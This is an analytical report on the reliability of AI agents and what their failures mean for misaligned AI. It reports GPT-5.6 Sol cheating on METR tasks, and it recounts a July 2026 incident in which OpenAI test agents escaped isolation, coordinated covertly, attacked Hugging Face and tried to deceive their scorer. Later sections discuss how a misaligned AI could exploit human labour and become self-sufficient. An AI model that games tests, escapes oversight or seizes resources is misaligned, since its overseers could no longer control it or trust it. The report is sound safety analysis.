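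The Weibull curve also makes agents look less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard rate does. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant hazard rate and about half a minute under a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. METR uses another type of curve, which fits slightly better. Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. These estimates differ so much that nobody knows how short a task must be for agents to complete it with near-perfect reliability.

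The average hazard rate across tasks can fall over time even if the agent becomes no less likely to fail as it works on any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. After several hours, nearly all the runs that have not failed are on easy tasks, so the average hazard rate has dropped even though it stayed constant within every task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of METR's type or the Weibull type, however precise, can rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

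Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of runs on the same task, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. For example, METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures therefore look more like a lack of ability than bad luck at some random step, so another attempt by the same model is unlikely to fix them.

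### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a long task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. In every turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the method was obvious, any mistake had to come from carrying it out.

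They point out that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% allowed a plan ten times longer in the earlier example, but it adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of one-step tasks.

Sinha and colleagues also found that planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns led it to make more mistakes in later ones. Larger models were affected too. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected and could also complete more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed over 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. A model that does not reason in this way might need to correct its whole record or start again from a clean summary, because redoing only the latest step would leave the earlier errors in the record.

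A longer task can reduce a model's accuracy even before anything has gone wrong. Zhao gave two openly available reasoning models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on these steps in all four experiments. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists needed in the prompt, although for one model these added only 144 tokens.

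### A million steps without an error

These results suggest that an agent should split a long task into short ones and keep irrelevant material from one out of the others. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves.

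MAKER gave each move to a fresh call of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received the current position and the method for choosing a move but no long history. It repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of the others. It also discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, since a model often produces these when its reasoning has gone wrong. If one answer in a thousand is wrong and the mistakes are independent, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves. MAKER completed the whole solution without an error. At that error rate, the same model working alone would have had practically no chance of doing so.

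The puzzle was unusually suitable, though. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method, each move had one right answer, and the position of the disks contained all the information the next call needed. (An agent with a computer would do better to write a short ordinary program, which also solves the puzzle perfectly.) Much of a harmful plan can't be divided into steps like these. An agent working out which employee to deceive, for example, has no fixed method to follow, and ten copies might suggest ten different employees, with no suggestion clearly wrong.

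### METR's latest measurements

Agents have improved faster than METR can build tasks to measure them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. By May, it warned that any time horizon measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR published its next update in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

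For the earlier example of a harmful plan that requires 160 hours of skilled work, this cuts the safety factor from 80 to 4. If the plan were as easy for agents as METR's tasks, two more doublings would reduce it to 1 in about seven months.

### Tasks with and without an automatic test

That condition may not hold, because agents do best on tasks where a computer can test the result. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's less checkable tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

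Companies' records of ordinary work show a similar gap. According to data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covered by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of tasks checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' own data that, at 80% reliability, time horizon estimates based on METR's method are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

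Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two of the models lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The lack of an automatic test is probably only one cause. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while an employee's work often depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. But METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

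A harmful plan would probably include some tasks whose success the agent can easily check and others whose success it can't. The agent can see whether a stolen password works or a copied model starts, so it can keep correcting such attempts until one succeeds, provided that the failures don't give it away. It has no comparable test of whether an employee believed a forged message. If nobody has stopped the agent, it also can't easily tell whether it has escaped notice or its operators are watching it and gathering evidence.

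### When the checker shares the flaw

In the calculation above, catching 99% of errors was enough for 10,000 steps. That rate is hard to achieve if the agent checks its own work, because it can't catch errors that it doesn't recognise as errors. Suppose 5% of its errors come from misconceptions that it still holds when it checks. Then it can catch at most 95% of its errors, and its chance of completing 10,000 steps cannot exceed 61%, however often it repeats the check.

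For example, an agent might wrongly believe that it can cancel a certain kind of bank transfer within 24 hours. If it reviews a plan that relies on this belief, it will approve the plan. This is a silent failure, and repeating the review does not help, just as adding redundant copies does not prevent common-cause failures. The agent needs evidence from another source, such as the bank's rules or a small trial transfer.

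Bad work can pass even a test that someone else wrote. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR planned to use, and in another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range of 13 to 11,400) if the runs with cheating were left out. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

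Whether this cheating is an error depends on the model's goal. If the model was trying to get a high score, it made no error, but its operators faced a silent failure. A misaligned agent that delegates work to copies of itself would face the same problem as the operators, because the copies could submit results that pass its tests without doing the job. The agent would need to notice this, as METR's reviewers did.

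### Failures that become more incoherent

The results on cheating concern models that consistently pursue the wrong aim, whereas *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines failures that follow no consistent aim. It provides the best evidence that long tasks could remain hard for a misaligned agent. The paper divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to give different answers to the same question. For squared error, the total is bias² + variance. "Error-incoherence" is the paper's term for the share of error that comes from variance.

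Failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting, even when the researchers accounted for task difficulty. In several settings, larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that fails this way might start on a harmful plan and then wander away from it.

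However, error-incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while errors become rarer. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 0.04, for a total error of 0.08 and an incoherence of 50%. If a later model has a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.015, incoherence rises to 75%, but total error falls by three quarters, to 0.02.

Variance is also easier to repair than bias. Averaging four independent answers divides the variance by four and leaves the bias unchanged, and MAKER's voting worked for much the same reason. The agents that spent 11 days proving Fermat's Last Theorem could make many incoherent attempts without ruining the proof, because a proof checker rejected every invalid step.

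Repetition helps only before an action takes effect. An agent can draft a message to a bank ten times and compare the drafts, but it can't take back the one it sends. If incoherence affects the decision to act rather than the preparation, the agent may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Incoherence is therefore a more serious obstacle to plans with many irreversible actions than to work on files the agent can restore.

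### Errors that look likely to remain

Careless slips, lost notes and code that does not run will probably cause fewer failed plans over time, because they are easy to detect and developers want to remove them. Misconceptions will last longer when feedback is slow. For instance, an agent may misjudge how a group of people will react and find out only after it has acted. An error in the agent's understanding of its own goal could last even longer, because the agent would use that understanding to judge the rest of its work.

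It is unclear how long these weaknesses will last. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is "borderline above the bar" on METR's test-design tasks, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so operators may not know when an agent has become good at them.

An agent may keep making the same mistakes in concealment because it seldom learns which of its actions people noticed. But developers can unintentionally provide that feedback. If they catch a model misbehaving and train it until they no longer see the behaviour, they may teach it either to stop misbehaving or to avoid being caught. METR raised this concern about OpenAI's future models. It found the cheating and concealment it saw in GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because they showed that OpenAI could still detect such behaviour,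 and said it could become more worried if later models appeared much better behaved.

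## How AI agents coped with crashes in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the best-documented case of AI agents working through crashes while doing something their developer did not intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' machines failed often enough that week to show how the agents responded to crashes, though nobody had planned the incident as a test of fragility.

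OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside account based on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### What the agents were trying to do

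The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on this message board.

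Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Some altered the records of their own actions, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

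OpenAI's scorer did not check the records. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. It was reasonable for the agents to think the scorer checked the records, since they had read the ExploitGym paper, and a commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the report pointed out that the published scoring code does include such a check. Extra copies do little to correct a shared misconception like this. An agent's run also ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not easily find out its score and tell the others.

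### An outage, an erased message board and a new one

Agents began leaving one another notes on the package server in May, during training, when one of them needed a missing file and asked whether anyone else had it. By late June, agents had gained administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded the server, which became unavailable late on July 4.

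OpenAI investigated on July 5, found signs of the intrusion and took the server offline. Early on July 6, it replaced the server with a fresh one, which erased all the agents' messages. It also closed the route the agents had used to gain control. The people leading the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

The first runs in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. About 20 hours later, agents were again exchanging messages, this time by a different method. At about 23:00 on July 8, another agent started what became the main message board. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

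The old board's messages were gone, so the new boards did not restore it. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the board that other agents had started five hours earlier. It noticed that many agents were using the same server and realised it could ask them for help.

A habit of using improvised channels probably survived the replacement. OpenAI reports that it had trained these agents while the earlier board existed, and that the training had reinforced this habit. Erasing the server could not remove it because it was in the model's weights. Nobody has tested whether a model without that training would also have started a board.

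Files left on the server could also help later agents, even if the agents that left them were no longer running. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found files from earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control.

### How the agents worked around crashes

About ten hours after starting the main board, its founder heard from an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, the limit on how much work an agent can do before its run ends. The founder decided that this agent could take over the research and sent it a compressed file of notes. The successor became a major organiser, and on July 9 it sent close to 20% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with the successor.

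The founder was still running, so this was a planned handover rather than failover after a crash. It meant the research could continue after the founder's budget ran out. Cotra's personal account of the investigation, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), describes projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes".

The agents also had to cope with waves of container resets. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its memory of recent work, but the messages it had posted remained on the board. Agents seem to have started saving copies of their notes there for this reason, which made the board a kind of checkpoint outside their own machines. One agent found messages it had written but could not remember writing. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased only 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

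One agent built a system that posted regular heartbeat messages, so the others could tell when a reset happened because the messages stopped. The agents used the heartbeats to study the resets. Unlike in Raft, a missing heartbeat did not trigger an automatic takeover.

A standby did take over in another case. A team of agents kept a modified file in shared storage and let only one member, which the investigators call B, write to it. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Another member, D, had its own copy and tested it, but hesitated because uploading it would break the rule. D looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded its copy when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and held off writing to the file.

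The team therefore avoided having two members in charge of the file at once, but this depended on B's cooperation, because nothing in the system would have stopped B from overwriting the file.

Two other agents agreed to check that each other's files were still there and unchanged, and to restore them if they weren't. They did this apparently so that the arrangement would keep working if either agent crashed or its run ended. Such explicit trades were rare, because most agents shared their findings without asking for anything in return.

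The agents also began to guard against false messages. On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then started to sign important messages digitally. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys for checking signatures and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Where these measures failed

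The agents were bad at predicting resets. They blamed memory errors until several agents reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory. One agent predicted the time of the next reset from very little data and was wrong. A later owner of the project tried many approaches without much progress, and large waves of resets around midnight on July 11 surprised the agents. Another agent then assumed that the waves came at regular intervals and persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next one, which did not come until much later. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no agent managed to trigger a reset on purpose.

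Agents split the files they shared on the board into hundreds or thousands of pieces to fit its short messages. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them, but the other 1,366 (23%) were corrupted or incomplete. Some agents seem to have stopped partway through sending a file. The investigators used a copy of the board that OpenAI made on July 20, so the agents may have had complete versions of some of the damaged files earlier.

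Experiments on the resets also destroyed at least one run. An agent called 53927 volunteered to try an action that others thought might cause a reset, and promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the others grew worried, concluded the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. 53927's transcript ends right after the experiment.

On the evening of July 9, several volunteer agents were running another risky test on themselves when they all stopped posting. Seven agents stopped running within five minutes, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the test was the cause. If it was, the agents brought on a common-cause failure by all running the same test.

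Their rules for sharing work often failed as well. One agent told the others to leave a set of files alone, but later found that something had changed them. Another proposed a risky action, gave everyone about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. D's countdown in the earlier case also gave the other agents a chance to object, but that only helps if they have time to read the message.

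### The end of many runs on July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. The investigators used an AI tool to help identify the 11 most important coordinators of the attack, and all 11 had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents unexpectedly, because the agents came from batches with different start times and had not discussed a moment when many budgets would run out.

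Activity on the board then fell a lot, partly because so many agents had been lost and partly because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Handing over notes and keeping a standby had worked when single agents were lost, but the agents had no similar arrangement for losing most of the board's coordinators at once.

Even so, the attack continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more passwords and keys from Hugging Face's systems on the afternoon of July 12 and copied private source code early on July 13. Later that day, they regained administrator control of OpenAI's package server, with a different agent as an important coordinator. An operator who saw only the drop in activity could have concluded that the attack was failing.

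Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Around that time, one agent mistook an error message for a sign that a service was overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realise until a week later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI started shutting down the ExploitGym runs on July 19, after a new alert, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. Four days later, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed.

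So the agents' breakdowns reduced the attack but did not end it or lead OpenAI to discover it. The July 4 outage did alert OpenAI to a problem, but the repair removed only part of the cause.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents deliberately risked their own runs for the group. For example, an agent might disable the program its task depended on to see whether a modified version would load in its place. If the modified version didn't load, the agent would almost certainly fail. Other agents left small programs behind to report on the scorer after their runs had ended.

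The successor that organised much of the research told some agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One agent allowed an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". Recruiters argued that one agent's loss could save hundreds of others, and sometimes put considerable pressure on volunteers.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen their flag and believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run early. No such check existed, so its sacrifice may have been pointless.

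Other agents were less willing. The agent that first suggested leaving programs behind removed its own just before submitting, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. Another promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Its reasoning suggests it eventually ran the experiment, but the investigators did not confirm this.

Most agents were motivated more by the scorer than by helping the group. When an AI tool classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group.

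These cases make crash counts even harder to interpret. An operator would probably count an agent that disabled itself as another crash, although the agent might have ended its run to give the other agents useful information.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained its internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In the tests, its models rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to methods the rules didn't allow. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board.

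OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environments, especially when tools or internet access were missing or broken. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time, and OpenAI's training process rewarded the result.

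The company tries to fix faulty training tasks, but says that with so many tasks, unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to ensure that a model can solve each one in the intended way. Because of these faults, the model practised getting around broken tools and was rewarded for it. The rate of this kind of probing rose during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

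Developers who reduce fragility through training in this way do so less deliberately than those who sell a service with automatic recovery. OpenAI wanted a persistent model, but it did not intend to teach the model to treat a missing tool as an obstacle to break through. Developers who rely on broken tools or blocked access to contain an agent may be relying on the same conditions that trained it to look for a way around them.

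The agents in the incident ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from ChatGPT. That result is only about attacks, so we can't tell from it whether the same setup would make agents any worse at recovering from a crash.

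### What the investigators could not see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. They could not run experiments on the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed details of how often resets happened and how agents studied them. The investigators did not consider these details important to their conclusions.

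Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Some of the stories of successful recovery could be exaggerated for the same reason. The message counts are more reliable because they come largely from the board itself.

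The investigators did not examine how the agents' runs ended, so they cannot say how many agents crashed, used up their budgets, submitted an answer or lost their machines to an outside process. This is a serious gap for judging fragility. Their data also cover only agents that interacted with the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so any agent that broke down before it found the board is missing from the data.

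The case also cannot show how much the improvised measures helped, because no similar group worked without them. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' aims and how much distracted from them. By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. They did much less to hide from people than to deceive the scorer, so the incident provides little evidence of how well the same measures would work for agents that had to keep their messages, backups and heartbeats secret.

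## Dependence on electricity, chips and human labour

AI systems depend on people to power, cool, repair and replace the machines they run on. The agents in the July incident could recover their notes from a message board, but they could not have replaced a failed cooling pump. This dependence may be the most lasting of their weaknesses, because a model can't remove it just by planning better or checking its work more carefully.

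Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that AI's dependence on electricity, chips and human labour makes it very unlikely that a rogue AI would wipe out humanity. They say an AI could do without people only if machines had taken over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction and the laying of internet cables, along with the logistics that connect them. Until then, a superintelligent system would presumably recognise that it needs people and try to preserve them. Richards and colleagues expect full automation to take a long time, and each major step to be a "natural checkpoint" where people could intervene.

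The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, but its main factual claim still holds, since no AI system can yet keep itself supplied with power and hardware. AI Impacts, a research group, goes further and says that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI. Even an AI that could in principle run the whole supply chain would be taking a risk by relying on untested skills. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because making chips is much harder to hide than lying about its goals.

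### A dispute about breakdown

In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Neyer (2022) argued that the main risk to an advanced AI would be breaking down. He was responding to a mathematical model in which powerful agents take resources from everyone around them. The agent in that model knows everything about its world, needs no physical parts, and owns resources that never decay. A real AI would depend on processors, cables and pumps that wear out, and on suppliers it could not fully observe.

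Such an AI could destroy something it needs by mistake, for instance by diverting electricity from a factory that makes the only pumps that fit its cooling system. Neyer suspects that working out where an AI's dependencies end may be computationally intractable, so its safest course might be to support the people and organisations around it. He doubts that copies would solve the problem, because two copies in different data centres could each conclude that the other was damaged.

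Donald Hobson commented on Neyer's post that its description fits an AI only when it first starts up. Later, he argued, the AI would have "multiply redundant everything" and self-repairing hardware, with around a 10^−40 chance of breaking down. He also found it inconsistent to expect an AI to rely on people with different goals while fearing an exact copy of itself.

Hobson's figure is a guess, and it leaves no room for common-cause failures. If a shared cause had a one-in-a-million chance of stopping every copy, the risk would be at least one in a million. That would still be low enough for almost any plan, so Hobson could be wrong by a factor of 10^34 without weakening his argument much. It is harder to explain how the AI would get such hardware.

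Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where he learned that getting a robot to reseat optical cables reliably is "really, really hard". He didn't deny that an AI could solve such problems, but asked why it would take the risk when people already do the work using about 90 watts each. Hobson answered that an AI planning on a cosmic timescale could accept robots ten times slower than people, as long as they were reliable.

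Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought the argument worked against an AI suddenly killing people but not against it gradually automating their work. Neyer welcomed this distinction and discussed what gradual replacement would look like. So the two sides disagreed mainly about how difficult and urgent it would be for an AI to become independent, and less about whether it would want to.

A third commenter, Aaro Salosensaari, raised a possibility that is worse for people. An AI might wrongly believe that it could run a chip factory better than the existing economy does, and wreck the economy by trying. The AI's dependence on the economy would not restrain it if it did not understand that dependence.

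### How long a data centre could run unattended

The parts of this dependence differ greatly in how soon their loss would matter. These are rough estimates for a large data centre that loses one of them while the others continue:

| What is missing | How long the data centre could continue | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Densely packed processors overheat and shut down |
| Grid electricity | One to three days | Batteries cover the first few minutes, then generators run until they use up their fuel |
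| Technicians | Weeks to months, with shrinking capacity | Software works around failed machines but can't repair them |
| Transport | Months | Stocks of spare parts run out, and so does generator fuel if the grid fails |
| New spare parts | Months | Technicians use up the stock, then take parts from other machines |
| New chips | Years | Existing processors continue until they wear out |

A data centre's electricity supply depends on human labour. Power stations need operators, and most need regular fuel deliveries. If everyone stopped work, the grid would probably fail within days and the data centre would stop soon afterwards, even though its processors might still have years of use left.

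A small system could avoid some of these limits. An AI that ran on a few processors with its own solar panels and batteries would not need the grid, and the panels can last about 30 years. It would need robots good enough to maintain the equipment and scavenge replacements. It could not run thousands of copies this way, but it might have time to learn to make more of what it needed.

### Ten years without new processors

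Suppose 9% of a data centre's processors fail each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after ten years would be 0.91^10, or 39%. Half would have failed after a little over seven years.

The 9% is an assumption. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. If the average is six years and the hazard rate is constant, 19% would survive for ten years. If GPUs mostly wear out at about the same age, almost none would. However, owners often replace working processors with more efficient ones, so the hardware may be able to last longer than its typical service life.

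Losing 9% of its processors each year would stop an AI only slowly. If a model needs 80 processors and the data centre starts with 100,000, the data centre could still run more than 480 copies after ten years. The number of working processors would take about 76 years to fall below 80. An AI that improved its software enough to do 10% more with each processor every year would lose no overall capacity.

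These figures assume that the surviving processors can still be used. Many AI servers hold eight processors. At the same failure rate, only 47% of such servers would still have all eight working after one year, and about one in 1,900 after ten. Software can often run on the remaining processors, but a failed power supply or network card may cut off all eight. A technician could recover them by replacing a cheap part, so without enough technicians, the servers could stop running long before working chips ran short.

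### Labour without informed consent

An AI can depend on people's labour without depending on their informed consent. A technician who replaces a failed disk rarely knows what the server is computing, and the staff of the power station that supplies it know even less. The price of renting a cloud server covers this labour, so a misaligned agent that had money and could pass for an ordinary customer could buy it without persuading any technicians to support its goals.

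Most of the workers a misaligned AI relied on could help it by doing their ordinary jobs, without agreeing to its plan. Hobson imagined an AI that poses as a remote chief executive and sets up a small company to make robots. The company's employees could believe they worked for an ordinary business. AI Impacts argues that winning the cooperation of all the relevant workers would be much harder than persuading a chosen few, which would be true if the workers had to agree to the AI's plan.

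Richards and colleagues consider whether an AI could manipulate people into building power plants for it. They recommend teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies already do against phishing. These measures could help an employee recognise a forged message, but they would help much less if the order was genuine, the customer paid on time, and the only deception was about the equipment's purpose.

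An AI that depends on human labour has a reason to keep people working, but not to leave them in control. Ngo pointed out that many rulers who needed cheap labour enslaved people to get it. Neyer accepted the danger but asked how an AI could enslave people without a single world government, since any state it did not control could attack its hardware. The threat of attack would be a real obstacle to open coercion, but it would do less to prevent people in many countries from willingly selling their labour to an AI or to a company it controls.

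Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discuss an extreme version in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he hopes and expects that people would not put up with it.

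An AI's dependence on human labour would not protect everyone equally. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, which is about 1% of humanity or less. Those workers rely on others for food, medicine and other goods, so an AI would have reason to preserve more people than that. The total could still be far less than the whole population, and it would shrink as machines took over more of the work.

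The workers could refuse to continue, which may be the most valuable protection that dependence offers. But enough of them would have to know that something was wrong and refuse. Refusing could also harm other people, because a power station that supplies a data centre may supply hospitals too. The more an economy relies on AI, the more reluctant people may be to switch it off.

The argument also applies only to AIs with long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An AI whose goal ends next week loses nothing if the grid fails next month. An AI can also do many kinds of harm without being self-sufficient. According to The Sociable, a report by the research organisation RAND lists the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four requirements for a true extinction threat, which demands much more of an AI than causing serious harm does.

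### Robots in factories and data centres

How long AI will need human labour depends largely on robots. Richards and colleagues expected robotics to keep lagging far behind AI because software, unlike physical machines, can copy itself almost instantly. Production of humanoid robots has since grown quickly. Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that shipments quadrupled this year, although most of the robots are still in labs and showrooms.

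Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 conflict. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, puts the worldwide total at more than 22,000. According to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, the head of a Chinese industry body said China alone shipped more than 40,000, or 97% of the global total. The two counts may define a humanoid robot differently.

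Numbers are also a poor measure of what the robots can do. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes how hard it is for a humanoid to separate two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't grip it if it uses too little.

Robot trials in data centres test more directly whether machines can maintain the hardware that AI runs on. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relays interviews by the magazine WIRED, describes trials in which robots swap network cables, restart servers and reseat components. Meta has tested two double-armed robots on cabling at its site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. They work under supervision and are slower than human technicians. One worker said a successful system could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles, but Meta has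 acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require.

Some remaining problems are basic. Meta's inventory-tracking robots struggle with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green warning light from a red one. Meta also says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands each year.

Engineers could get around some of these difficulties by redesigning the hardware so that robots can handle it more easily. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres in space where a simple machine swaps cartridges of processors and storage, much as an automated tape library handles tapes. Such a machine has fewer possible movements than a general-purpose arm, so it is easier to test and more consistent. This is only a design, but the same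 approach could work on the ground. A robot that can't reseat today's optical cables might be able to swap a cartridge with a connector designed for robots.

Developers have commercial reasons to build such systems. Microsoft Research's *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024) describes a vision of software-controlled robots repairing cloud hardware, which would return failed equipment to service sooner. As with automatic restarts, a misaligned AI might not have to arrange its own repairs, because its developers would already have automated them.

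### Estimates of when AI could do without people

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need chips, power, and robots to build and maintain both. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one existing within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

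Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the limit is probably their brains more than their bodies, in which case better AI could quickly make existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, energy efficiency and durability. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

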